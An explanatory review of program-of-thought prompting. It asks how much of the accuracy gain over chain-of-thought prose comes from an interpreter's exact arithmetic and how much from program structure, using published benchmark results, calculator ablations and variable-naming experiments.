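# How much of the gain from program-of-thought prompting comes from exact arithmetic, and how much from program structure

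## What changes when a language model writes a program instead of prose?

In program-of-thought prompting (PoT), a large language model answers a numerical question by writing a short program that sets out the solution. An interpreter, usually Python's, then runs the program to get the answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. At almost the same time, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) published a near-identical method, Program-aided Language Models (PAL), in *PAL*. Later authors tend to treat the two as one technique. For instance, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, list both under prompting that executes generated code. PoT here refers to either method.

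Both founding papers reported that the same model was more accurate when it wrote a program than when it reasoned in prose. The obvious explanation is that Python does the arithmetic without mistakes, but programs differ from prose in several other ways that might also help.

### The three formats

All of this work relies on few-shot prompting, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) made popular with OpenAI's GPT-3. The user writes a prompt containing solved examples, usually fewer than ten, followed by a new question. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a question and y is its answer. The model continues the pattern to answer the new question, and its weights do not change.

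*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added reasoning t to each example, turning the pairs into triples (x, t, y). In its standard example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the text works through 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer, 11. After a few such examples, the model writes out its own reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. The model does every calculation itself, using the same next-word prediction for the digits after an equals sign as for the rest of the sentence, and those digits can be wrong.

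The usual benchmark is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the vast majority need no explicit variable. Half of the numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8, according to a count by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh that Gao and colleagues cite. The benchmark is old enough that models have probably been trained on parts of it, so recent scores may partly reflect memorization. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs of this leakage in four small open models.

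Cobbe and colleagues also supplied the intermediate format, calculator-annotated chain-of-thought. In their training solutions, a calculation looks like `4*2 = <<4*2=8>>8`. At test time, when the model has written a well-formed expression inside the double brackets, Python's `eval` function computes the value, which replaces whatever the model would have written after the equals sign. If the expression raises an error or takes too long, the model supplies its own number. Wei and colleagues used a cruder version that needs no training. They let the model finish, ran `eval` over the equations it had written, and carried corrected results into later equations by string matching. The trained model can use each corrected number as it writes the rest of the solution, but in Wei and colleagues' version the corrections come after the model has written everything using its own arithmetic. In both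 versions, the tool evaluates only the expressions that the model writes.

In PoT, each example pairs a question with a program. Gao and colleagues leave the final answer y out of their examples, giving (x, t) instead of (x, t, y), because the interpreter will supply it. They run the program once, after the model has finished writing it, so the model never receives any intermediate values.

### One problem in all three

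Gao and colleagues illustrate their method with a word problem about a bakery. The bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store, which leaves 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74 loaves.

In prose, the model adds 93 and 39 to get 132 and then writes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the model should have added the 6 because returned loaves go back into the stock.

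A calculator does not help here. In the bracket notation, the two steps would be `<<93+39=132>>` and `<<200-132-6=62>>`. The calculator would return 132 and 62, the same numbers the model would have written without it.

The program, which the 2023 conference version of *PAL* prints in full, looks like this without its comments:

```
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold_morning = 93
loaves_sold_afternoon = 39
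loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - loaves_sold_morning
         - loaves_sold_afternoon + loaves_returned
```

The interpreter returns 74 because the model put a plus sign in front of `loaves_returned`. If the model had put a minus sign there, Python would have returned 62, so exact arithmetic had nothing to do with avoiding the mistake. It is hard to say why the model got the sign right in the program and wrong in prose. It may have helped to have the word "returned" right beside the operator, or to list all four quantities before combining them. It may also be luck, since this is one output per format, chosen as an illustration. The example is slightly awkward for the paper, which presents its method as a remedy for correct reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, because here the prose reasoning was itself wrong.

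A real case appears in Kabra and colleagues (2024), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*. Four people share a room, the electricity costs $100 a month, and the question is what each pays in a year. The prose reasoning multiplies 100 by 12 to get 1,200, correctly decides to divide by 4, and then states that 1200/4 is 1200. The program gives 300. A calculator would give 300 too, provided that it receives the bare expression. (The model wrote "$1200/4 roommates", which Python cannot evaluate as it stands, so something has to strip out the dollar sign and the noun.)

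The bakery error is a formulation error, because the model turned the words into the wrong expression, while the electricity error is a calculation error. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) likewise distinguishes abstract formulation from arithmetic computation and measures the two abilities separately.

### Sorting the differences

Five things change when a model moves from prose to an executed program. They fall into three groups.

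| What changes | In prose | In an executed program | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sums | The model predicts the digits | The interpreter computes them | Arithmetic |
| Stored values | The model copies numbers from its own earlier text | The interpreter looks them up | Other execution |
| Loops, lists, equation solvers | The model writes out every pass and every line of algebra | A few lines of code do the work | Other execution |
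| Named quantities | Optional, and often just "it" or "the total" | Every stored value has a name | Structure |
| Explicit steps | A sentence can fold several together | Usually one statement per step | Structure |

Arithmetic is the part a calculator could do equally well. Other execution is everything else the interpreter does when it runs the program. Structure is the program's form, which is the same whether or not anything runs it.

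The electricity bill example also shows why storing values should be considered separately from arithmetic. Suppose the reasoning had continued for another step and used the yearly total again. A calculator applied afterward, replacing the wrong quotient of 1200 with 300 by string matching, could not distinguish that quotient from the correct yearly total, which is also 1200. In a program, the two values would have different names, so this confusion could not arise.

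Variable names are the hardest item to classify because they serve two purposes. The interpreter uses a name only to look up a value, so `loaves_returned` works no better than `d`. A meaningful name may also help the model track what the number stands for as it writes the program. Only this second effect counts as structure, and an experimenter can isolate it by replacing the names with single letters and still running the program.

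Breaking a problem into explicit steps can easily explain why a program of several lines does better than a single large equation. But chain-of-thought prose already comes in steps, so decomposition is a weaker explanation of why the program does better than prose, unless the steps in a program are somehow cleaner.

A few differences don't fit this sorting. The two prompts contain different example text. Prose needs an extra rule for picking out the final answer, and a program can crash and return nothing. Programs are also more uniform. Kabra and colleagues found that they mostly follow one layout, in which the model sets the values, calculates, and returns the result, so attempts differ mostly in the calculation. A program can also contain prose. Chen and colleagues noticed that a model given no examples sometimes reasoned in the comments, and they lowered the probability of the `#` character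 to discourage this.

### How the founding papers explain the gain

Chen and colleagues start with three weaknesses of language models. Models make arithmetic errors, particularly with large numbers. They cannot solve complicated equations, such as polynomial or differential ones. They are also very inefficient at iteration, because in prose they must write out every pass.

One example is a Fibonacci problem, in which each number is the sum of the two before it and the procedure runs for 50 rounds. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A loop of a few lines avoids these errors. The other example asks for an unknown interest rate and leads to a cubic equation. The program declares `interest_rate` as an unknown, builds the relevant sums under descriptive names, and passes the equation to SymPy, a Python algebra library,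 to solve.

Of the three weaknesses, a calculator could fix only the arithmetic errors. Solving equations and iterating require other kinds of execution. None of the three concerns structure, but Chen and colleagues discuss it separately when they compare PoT with simply having the model write the whole equation. PoT differs, they say, in that it breaks the equation into several steps and ties meanings to variables, which they say helps to ground the model in language.

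Gao and colleagues give the same two-part account. They argue that models are good at breaking a problem into steps but bad at carrying the steps out, so the model should write the steps and the interpreter should run them. One of their example programs counts the vegetables in a list that also includes chairs and fridges. The model picks out the vegetables and enters them in a dictionary (a table of names and quantities), and Python adds up the quantities. They also insist on variable names like `num_apples_in_basket`, which they say keep the code linked to the things in the question. Python doesn't use that link, so any benefit would have to come from its effect on the model.

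Surveys still combine the two explanations. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes code as both a means of execution and a structured medium for reasoning, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) attributes the improved reliability to traces that are both structured and executable.

Of the three weaknesses, only arithmetic errors should matter much on GSM8K, because its problems are short, seldom need an unknown, and almost never call for a long loop. If these weaknesses fully explain the gain from writing programs, prose with a calculator should do nearly as well on GSM8K as a program does. If it does much worse, something else in the program is helping, whether that is the machine's storage of values or the structure.

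### Why a plain comparison cannot tell

Suppose a model gets the bakery and electricity bill problems wrong in prose and right when it writes programs. Its score rises by two, and both improvements count the same, although exact arithmetic explains only one of them. Over a whole benchmark, the experimenter gets a single difference in accuracy that depends on at least three unknowns.

Reading individual answers helps, but it can also mislead. Wei and colleagues give an example in which a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. The model LaMDA, which they had told to write only an equation, wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. They present this as a failure to understand the question, which it is, because the 20 counts minutes, not points. But the expression equals 9, the right answer, so if a calculator had evaluated it, the answer would have been marked correct even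 though the formulation makes no sense.

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing prose with executed code changes both the form of the reasoning and what carries it out. The paper therefore adds a middle case, simulated execution, in which the model writes a program and then works out its result without an interpreter. Comparing this with prose tests the change in form, since the model does the calculating in both cases, while comparing it with PoT tests the effect of the interpreter, since both use a program. Gao and colleagues had already tried a version of this in 2022 to find out whether the benefit came from the Python prompt or from the interpreter. Another middle case is prose with a calculator, where the model hands over only the arithmetic. Any further gain from using a program must come from the rest of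 execution, from program structure, or from the shortcomings of the calculator itself.

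## How much of the gain does a calculator recover?

In 2022, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 63.1% of GSM8K problems in prose, 65.4% in prose with a calculator, and 71.6% by writing programs for Python to run. The calculator recovered about a quarter of the gain from switching to programs, and less than a tenth on three other benchmarks. These results suggest that exact arithmetic is a minor part of why programs help, but its true share could be much higher because the calculator was crude and the prompts differed in more than format.

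### Attaching a calculator to finished text

Wei and colleagues' calculator was a script that ran only on finished text. It corrected each equation in turn and carried the result forward by string matching. In the simplest case, the model sets up the right calculation but gets the wrong answer. For example, when Google's LaMDA was asked how many thorns there are on 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, it wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300. Python returns the correct answer, 600.

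String matching matters when the reasoning contains several equations. Suppose the model had written 3 × 25 = 65 and then 65 × 8 = 520. The script would correct 65 to 75, find "65" in the second equation, change that equation to 75 × 8, and get 600. Without string matching, the answer would have stayed at 520.

### The calculator's share

Chen and colleagues compared this kind of calculator with plain prose and with PoT on four benchmarks: GSM8K, SVAMP (1,000 short arithmetic problems), AQuA (253 multiple-choice algebra questions) and TabMWP (7,861 questions about tables). The scores below are percentages for Codex.

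| Benchmark | Prose | Prose with calculator | Program | Calculator's gain | Program's gain | Calculator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 27% |
| SVAMP | 76.4 | 77.0 | 85.2 | 0.6 | 8.8 | 7% |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 45.3 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0% |
| TabMWP | 65.2 | 65.8 | 73.2 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 8% |

The last column divides the calculator's gain by the program's gain, with both measured from plain prose:

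share = (prose with calculator − prose) / (program − prose)

On GSM8K, the calculator recovers 2.3 of the program's 8.5-point gain, or about 27%. The calculator produced a net increase of about 30 correct answers, and the program about 112. On SVAMP, the calculator's net gain was only 6 problems, against 88 for the program, so different results on a handful of problems could have doubled its share or reduced it to zero.

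Calculators did little for the other large models of the time. GPT-3 gained 2.7 points on GSM8K, 1.4 on SVAMP, 0.5 on TabMWP and nothing on AQuA. Chen and colleagues also tested this version of GPT-3 with programs, and it scored 60.4 on GSM8K and 80.1 on SVAMP, against 46.9 and 68.9 with prose. The calculator therefore recovered 20% of the gain from programs on GSM8K and about 12% on SVAMP, close to the shares for Codex.

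With a calculator, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, gained 1.7 points on GSM8K, 0.8 on SVAMP and nothing on AQuA. Chen and colleagues give no program score for it. According to Gao and colleagues, PaLM's developers tried Python programs on GSM8K and got lower accuracy than with prose. When programs lower accuracy, the calculator's share of the gain has no useful meaning because there is no gain to divide.

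### Why the AQuA figure is exactly zero

Wei and colleagues tested five models on AQuA, and the calculator left every score unchanged to the decimal. The likelier explanation is that AQuA answers are letters, and the script corrects numbers only after the model has picked a letter, so the corrections don't change its choice. It is less likely that none of the five models made an arithmetic error that mattered.

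Chen and colleagues ran the program, gave its result back to the model, and asked for the closest option. The model therefore chose its answer after seeing an exact value, which gave the program an advantage over the calculator here. A fair test would give the calculator's result back to the model in the same way.

Even a fair test might show that a calculator recovers a small share of the gain on AQuA. Chen and colleagues sorted the questions by type and found that programs helped most with linear and polynomial equations, iteration, symbolic manipulation and combinatorics. On the questions they labeled arithmetic, prose and programs did about equally well. So much of the gain on AQuA probably comes from equation solvers and loops, which a calculator doesn't have.

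### Corrections that go missing

Chen and colleagues saw that their calculator results were poor and blamed the method's "rigid post-processing step", which they said failed to catch many of the errors it should have. It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose a model writes:

> There are 7 boxes of 8 pens, so 7 × 8 = 54 pens. Half of them are blue, which makes 27. The answer is 27.

The script changes 54 to 56, then looks for "54" in the equations that follow. It finds no match because the model halved the number in words, so the answer stays at 27 when it should be 28. The script can also miss a number that the model writes as 1250 in one place and 1,250 in another, unless it allows for the comma. In a program, the second step would be something like `blue = pens / 2`, which uses whatever value `pens` has.

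There is a rough way to estimate how much the script missed. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong GSM8K answers from LaMDA and judged that 8% of them, or four answers, were correct except for the arithmetic. LaMDA got 85.7% of the benchmark wrong in prose, so a perfect calculator should have added about 6.9 points. The actual gain was 3.5 points, from 14.3 to 17.8, which is about half. (Another 34% of the answers contained arithmetic errors along with other mistakes, so fixing the arithmetic alone would not have saved them.)

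No one has published a similar reading for Codex with this calculator, but LaMDA's figures allow two guesses. If 8% of Codex's wrong answers needed only a calculator, as LaMDA's did, a perfect one would have added 3.0 points on GSM8K, or about 35% of the gain. If the script instead caught half of what it should have, a perfect calculator would have added about 4.5 points, or just over 50% of the gain. Both guesses depend on four answers from a much weaker model, so they suggest only that 27% is probably too low.

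### Corrections that do harm

The script can also spoil correct answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct answers too, and two contain equations that are false as written. In one problem, a store hires 60 elves, a third of them quit, and then ten more leave. The model wrote 60 − 1/3 = 40, then 40 − 10 = 30. It had clearly subtracted a third of 60, and 30 is the right answer. But Python evaluates 60 − 1/3 as 59.67, and string matching would carry this into the next equation, giving 49.67.

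The other answer concerns a discount of 20 cents a gallon on 10 gallons of gas. The model wrote 20 × 10 = 2 dollars and subtracted 2 from 30 to get 28. A calculator that evaluated 20 × 10 as written would make the discount 200 and the final price −170.

In both cases, the model's arithmetic was better than its notation. Errors like these may explain why the calculator slightly lowered some scores. On ASDiv, another set of elementary word problems, Codex fell from 80.4 to 80.0, GPT-3 from 71.3 to 71.1, and PaLM from 73.9 to 72.6. Wei and colleagues don't explain the drops. Chen and colleagues report 85.2 for programs on ASDiv, so the calculator's share of the gain for Codex would be about −8%.

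Loose notation does more harm in a program than in prose, since Python would also evaluate `60 - 1/3` as 59.67. But the model writes a program before seeing the result, so it can't write down a number that makes up for a bad expression. Prompts with programs also show the model expressions that have to work when run, whereas prose examples only have to make sense to a reader. Part of the calculator's poor results may therefore come from running expressions that the model never wrote to be run.

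### When the same calculator helps a lot

The crude calculator helped weaker models far more. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, rose from 12.5 to 28.3 on SVAMP and from 19.1 to 42.7 on MAWPS, a collection of mostly short word problems. LaMDA rose from 57.9 to 69.3 on MAWPS. Codex gained only 0.7 points on MAWPS, but it already scored 92.6 without the calculator.

These problems usually take one or two steps, so the script seldom had to carry a correction forward. When a model could write the right expression but not work it out, the script evidently found many of the errors. This makes it harder to attribute Codex's gain of only 0.6 points on SVAMP to a flaw in the script. Codex probably made few arithmetic errors on such easy sums.

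On GSM8K, a calculator raised UL2's score by just 2.5 points, from 4.4% to 6.9%. UL2 rarely produced a correct chain of several steps, so exact arithmetic could fix few of its answers.

### Differences between the prompts

The program prompts were also tuned more than the prose prompts. Wei and colleagues wrote eight prose examples without trying to optimize them and used the same eight on every arithmetic benchmark except AQuA. Chen and colleagues generally wrote programs for 10 to 20 problems, then used a small validation set to choose the best four to eight for each benchmark. The prose scores Chen and colleagues report for Codex on GSM8K, SVAMP and AQuA are identical to those of Wei and colleagues, with and without the calculator, so they appear to have reused the published numbers. If so, part of the program prompts' advantage in the table comes from better examples.

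The choice of examples can matter as much as a calculator. LaMDA's score on GSM8K ranged from 14.3 to 17.6 depending on which member of Wei's team wrote the prose examples, and it was 11.1 with a deliberately concise set. The calculator added 3.5 points.

Gao and colleagues controlled for this by using the same example problems for prose and for programs. Codex scored 65.6 on GSM8K in prose and 72.0 with PAL, a gain of 6.4 points. They compare this with the 2.3 points that Wei and colleagues gained from a calculator, which makes the calculator's share 36%. However, the two gains come from different runs, and Gao and colleagues' score for prose alone was slightly higher than Wei and colleagues' score for prose with a calculator, so the prose score changed more between runs than it did when a calculator was added.

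On SVAMP, the choice of examples makes a bigger difference. PAL scored 79.4 and PoT scored 85.2, although both used the same model and executed Python. Gao and colleagues' own prose run scored 74.8, so the gain from programs was 4.6 points, roughly half of what Chen and colleagues found. The calculator's 0.6 points are 13% of this smaller gain, compared with 7% of the larger one. On ASDiv, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because PAL's 79.6 is above Gao and colleagues' prose score of 76.9 but below the 80.4 that Wei and colleagues reported.

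These corrections mostly raise the calculator's share of the gain, but they don't make it large. On GSM8K, where PAL and PoT nearly agree, the measured share is between a quarter and somewhat over a third. It is perhaps half if the script missed as many errors as LaMDA's answers suggest. On SVAMP, the share stays below a quarter under any of these pairings.

### The missing financial results

Arithmetic ought to matter most on financial questions, which involve large and awkward numbers. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on three financial benchmarks that ask about tables and text. Its score rose from 40.4 to 64.5 on FinQA, from 45.6 to 64.6 on ConvFinQA, and from 61.4 to 69.0 on TATQA. The first two gains are more than twice as large as any on the word problems. Chen and colleagues attribute them mainly to avoiding miscalculation with large numbers, such as those in the millions.

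The lack of calculator results for the three financial benchmarks is a serious gap in the evidence, because these are the benchmarks where exact arithmetic is most likely to matter. Their gains add up to 50.7 points, compared with 34.1 for the four benchmarks that have calculator results. If a calculator recovered most of the gain on FinQA and ConvFinQA, exact arithmetic would explain a much larger share of the overall gain than those four benchmarks suggest.

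Small rounding errors can't explain the FinQA gap. Chen and colleagues knew the model would struggle with precise decimals, so they accepted a prose answer if it was within 0.1% of the correct value. The remaining errors must be larger miscalculations or mistakes of another kind, such as taking the wrong figure from a table.

Chen and colleagues also had Codex answer each question 40 times and took the most common answer. When Codex reasoned in prose, this majority voting raised its GSM8K score from 63.1 to 78.0 but its FinQA score only from 40.4 to 44.4. Voting removes occasional slips, but it can't help if the model almost never gets a sum right, as one would expect with numbers in the millions. However, voting also added only 3.6 points to the FinQA score for programs, which have no arithmetic errors to remove. So the model may also be misreading the same questions in the same way each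 time.

### Calculators that work while the model writes

Most of the script's problems would disappear if the calculator supplied each result as soon as the model finished an expression. The model would then have 56 in its context, instead of 54, when it wrote "half of them". If it wrote 60 − 1/3 and got 59.67 elves, it could detect the error.

Cobbe and colleagues built a calculator like this into the first models trained on GSM8K, using the double-bracket notation. After people wrote the solutions, a combination of fixed rules and a trained language model inserted the brackets, often skipping lines that could have had them. The calculator also had small bugs, which Cobbe and colleagues estimate lowered most results by less than 1%.

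Every model in the study used the calculator, so there is no score without it from which to work out its gain. But even with most of the arithmetic taken care of, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, trained on the full set of solutions, solved only 20.6% of the test problems.

In *Calc-X and Calcformers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) compare models with and without an inline calculator. They converted seven existing datasets, with over 300,000 solutions in total, into a common format that marks each calculation with tags. When the model closes a tag, the algebra library SymPy computes the expression and inserts the result, and the model continues. They trained small T5-family models on this data and trained matching models without a calculator on the original datasets.

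| Model | GSM8K without | GSM8K with | SVAMP without | SVAMP with | AQuA without | AQuA with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-L (700 million parameters) | 17.0 | 34.2 | 18.2 | 34.4 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| T5-XL (3 billion) | 19.2 | 39.6 | 24.7 | 44.7 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Flan-XL (3 billion) | 24.2 | 39.4 | 24.0 | 46.7 | 20.8 | 31.2 |

Scores on GSM8K and SVAMP roughly doubled, but two of the three models barely improved on AQuA. Kadlčík and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where their conversion found only 1.6 calculations per AQuA solution on average, and say the models learned to use the calculator inconsistently as a result. As with Wei and colleagues' script, the calculator could only fix the calculations that were passed to it.

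T5-L and LaMDA had similar GSM8K scores in prose, 17.0 and 14.3, but the inline calculator added 17.2 points to T5-L's score and the script added only 3.5 to LaMDA's. The timing of the corrections may explain some of the difference in gains. But T5-L is also much smaller than LaMDA and had trained on thousands of similar problems, so it may have learned to set up the steps without learning to do the arithmetic, which is when a calculator helps most.

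Besides the tags, the training data also differed in step size. Some of the original datasets give each solution as one nested expression, such as (2 − 8) + (2 − 8) × (50% + 3), which Kadlčík and colleagues split into single operations for the calculator. Their models may have benefited from the smaller steps as well as from the exact results.

*Toolformer* (2023) avoids that difficulty by switching the calculator off in a model that has already learned to use it. The model is GPT-J, trained on web text with calls to several tools inserted wherever the tool's result made the following words easier to predict. The experimenters disabled the tools by assigning zero probability to the symbol that starts a call. Enabling the tools raised the score from 6.3 to 29.4 on SVAMP, from 14.8 to 40.4 on ASDiv, and from 15.0 to 44.0 on MAWPS. The model used the calculator on 97.9% of the problems.

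These are large gains from a tool that handles only the four basic operations and rounds to two decimal places. But the prompts contained no worked reasoning, and the model could make only one call per problem. In effect, the experiment compares guessing an answer with writing a single expression for the calculator to evaluate. It doesn't measure what a calculator adds to several steps of reasoning in prose, and it has no results for GSM8K.

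### Learning when to use the calculator

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, built a calculator into a Llama model so that it does arithmetic internally, without writing intermediate steps. The model reached 98% to 99% on BigBench Arithmetic, including multiplication. Because that benchmark consists of arithmetic tasks, the result doesn't show how much the calculator would help with word problems.

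For word problems, the model also has to decide when to calculate and what to enter. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models a calculator with separate actions for opening it and pressing each button. Pressing "=" returns the result to the text. They trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. If none of a model's attempts at a problem succeeded, they also ran alternative attempts that forced it to open the calculator at a plausible point, and rewarded it if this led to a better outcome.

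They compared this with other ways of training a model to use the same calculator, including standard reinforcement learning with the button-free interface. On GSM8K problems with enlarged numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% with standard training and 52.3% with forced calculator calls. Replacing written calls with button presses raised the score only slightly, to 53.7%. The calculator was equally exact in all three cases, so the gap of about 20 points came from how the model had learned to use it.

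Part of the reason may be that models sometimes bypass the calculator. In a related number puzzle, Yue and colleagues noticed that a model trained on example calculator calls did part of a calculation in its own text and then entered the wrong result into the calculator. This is less likely with an executed program, because the model normally refers to intermediate results by name instead of entering their values. The gain from a calculator therefore depends partly on how the model uses it, and a single comparison with and without one can badly underestimate how much exact arithmetic could help.

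### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments compares a reliable inline calculator with an executed program on the same model and problems. *Toolformer*, Kadlčík and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues all use calculators that respond while the model writes, but they don't compare them with programs. Chen and colleagues test programs, but their calculator runs only after the model has finished writing.

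In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-8B on the same 1,353 questions with matched settings. One version answered in prose, one wrote Python, and one wrote Lean, a programming language best known for checking mathematical proofs. On 500 new word problems with six-digit numbers, the prose version scored 38.4%, the Python version 95.0% and the Lean version 94.6%. The matched training removes the worry about tuned examples, and the similar Python and Lean scores suggest that the gain doesn't depend on anything specific to Python.

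The gap of more than 56 points is much larger than any in the 2022 results, and one would expect a calculator to help with six-digit sums. Liu and Ran compared only three versions of the model. A fourth, trained on the same questions to write prose with inline calculations, would show how much of that gap arithmetic can close.

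## What do meaningful names and separate steps add when the program is still run?

In 2022, both founding papers tested programs with parts removed while still running them in the interpreter. When Codex had to use single letters as variable names, its programs scored slightly lower on GSM8K than its prose, even though Python did every calculation. Its score fell much further when it had to write each solution as one expression. Exact arithmetic was therefore not enough to beat prose on GSM8K. The same changes lowered scores far less on short problems and financial questions, and models do well with meaningless names when trained on programs that use them.

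### One problem written four ways

Gao and colleagues illustrate the naming experiment with a question about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. How much money does she have left? With meaningful names, the program looks something like this:

```
starting_money = 23
bagel_count = 5
price_each = 3
money_spent = bagel_count * price_each
money_left = starting_money - money_spent
```

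With single letters, it becomes:

```
a = 23
b = 5
c = 3
d = b * c
e = a - d
```

With single letters and comments:

```
# what Olivia starts with
a = 23
# how many bagels she buys
b = 5
# cost of one bagel
c = 3
# cost of all the bagels
d = b * c
# what she still has
e = a - d
```

As one expression, it is just:

```
23 - 5 * 3
```

All four give 8, and Python does the same multiplication and subtraction each time. If a model is less accurate in one of these styles, it must be writing more programs that are wrong or don't run.

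The single expression has no intermediate results to name, and it also changes the order in which the model works. Once the model has written `23 -`, it has to subtract something, although it hasn't yet written down what the bagels cost. In the other three versions, it works out the cost first. The order matters little in the bagel problem, but a GSM8K problem can take eight steps.

### What Codex lost

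The table gives Codex's scores in percent. The first column of results is from Gao and colleagues, and the other three are from Chen and colleagues.

| Format | GSM8K (Gao) | GSM8K (Chen) | SVAMP | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning | 19.7 | 19.7 | 69.9 | 25.6 |
| Prose | 63.1 | 63.1 | 76.4 | 40.4 |
| One expression | 47.8 | 45.8 | 81.9 | 58.9 |
| Single letters | 59.0 | 60.2 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
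| Single letters with comments | 69.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Full program | 71.8 | 71.6 | 85.2 | 64.5 |

The two papers agree closely on GSM8K. In Chen and colleagues' results, removing the meaningful names lowers the score by 11.4 points, and then merging the steps into one expression lowers it by another 14.4. The same two changes lower the score by 1.4 and 1.9 points on SVAMP, and by 2.9 and 2.7 on FinQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger loss on GSM8K to its more complex questions, which involve more variables. That fits the bagel example, where it is easy to remember what `d` stands for but would be harder to keep track of a dozen letters.

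Neither paper tested programs that name the starting quantities and then combine them in a single expression, as the bakery program did with its loaves. That test would show how much of the loss comes from missing names and how much from missing intermediate steps.

One-line code solved 47.8% of the problems and direct answering solved 19.7%, though the model writes no intermediate reasoning in either case. These scores don't support Gao and colleagues' claim that one-line code brings accuracy down to the level of direct answering. Writing an expression for Python to evaluate evidently helps a model a lot when it would otherwise have to guess, as *Toolformer* also found with its calculator.

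### Where exact arithmetic is not enough

On GSM8K, programs with single-letter variable names scored below prose in both papers. Python makes no arithmetic mistakes, so the model must have set up more of the problems wrongly. In Chen and colleagues' test, 28.4% of Codex's programs failed with meaningful names and 39.8% failed with single letters. These extra failures outweighed the gain from having Python do the arithmetic.

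The gap between programs with single-letter variable names and prose is small. Chen and colleagues found a gap of 2.9 points, or about 38 problems out of 1,318, which could be chance. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 4.1 points, or 6.6 using the 65.6% prose score from their main experiment. Two similar results make chance less likely, and reordering the examples in the prompt changed Gao and colleagues' scores by only about a point for prose and less for programs.

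They saw the same pattern on two tasks with little arithmetic. In one, the model reads about a row of colored objects and answers questions such as what color the object to the right of the stress ball is. The program puts the objects in a list, finds the stress ball and takes the next item. The other task asks for dates, such as the date a week from today. Full programs scored 95.1% on the objects and 76.2% on the dates, against 86.3% and 64.8% for prose. Deleting the comments lowered accuracy slightly. Also replacing the names with random characters lowered it below prose on both tasks, a total loss of more than 8.8 points on the objects and more than 11.4 on the dates. So having the interpreter search lists and handle dates, and not just do arithmetic, still wasn't enough to beat prose when the program had no comments or meaningful names.

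### Where it nearly is

On SVAMP and FinQA, by contrast, programs with single-letter variable names beat prose by 7.4 and 21.2 points. Even the single expression, which has neither names nor steps, beat prose by 5.5 and 18.5 points.

Calculator scores are missing for financial questions, but the FinQA result is a partial substitute. Having Python evaluate a single expression is close to pure arithmetic offloading, and it recovered 18.5 of the 24.1 points (77%) that full programs gained over prose. Names and steps can't explain those 18.5 points because the expression has none. Better-chosen examples might explain some of them, but probably not most. A good calculator would therefore probably recover much more of the gain on FinQA than the 27% that the crude one recovered on GSM8K.

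### Prose has names and steps too

The low score of single-letter programs on GSM8K shows that meaningful words are valuable, but it doesn't establish that program structure is what makes PoT work. Prose also names quantities and completes steps, as in "the bagels cost $15 in total", so single-letter programs lack something that both prose and ordinary programs have. The result leaves open whether meaningful words help more in a program than in prose.

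A little algebra makes this clearer. Suppose that the effects simply add up. Let E be the gain from execution, S any gain from laying out the solution as a program instead of prose, and W the loss from taking meaningful names out of the program. Gao and colleagues' scores then give:

E + S = 71.8 − 63.1 = 8.7

E + S − W = 59.0 − 63.1 = −4.1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives W = 12.8. But E and S appear only as a sum, so the naming experiment can't separate them. Single-letter programs would still score 59.0 even if execution accounted for all 8.7 points and structure for none.

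Gao and colleagues conclude that combining text with program statements works better than using either alone, treating prose as the version with text but no program statements. But switching to prose also removes the interpreter, so the drop from 71.8 to 63.1 doesn't measure what the program statements add. A useful further test would be to remove the meaningful names from the prose as well, with solutions such as "A is 23, B is 5 and C is 3, so D is 15". If accuracy with prose also fell by about 13 points, names would be equally useful in both formats.

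Python ignores comments, yet adding them to single-letter programs raised the score from 59.0 to 69.0, recovering 78% of the points lost by removing meaningful names. In these programs, the model writes a short description of each step and then an expression for Python to evaluate. This is close to prose with a calculator that never misses an equation, except that Python also stores the values. The commented programs beat prose by 5.9 points, about two-thirds of the full program's gain, or a little over half if the higher prose score of 65.6 is used. Both fractions are well above the crude calculator's 27%, so its flaws may explain much of its poor result.

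### Are single letters just unfamiliar?

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Codex was trained on code in which most names are meaningful. Programs with single-letter variable names might therefore fail because they differ from that code, rather than because the model needs meaningful names to keep track of quantities.

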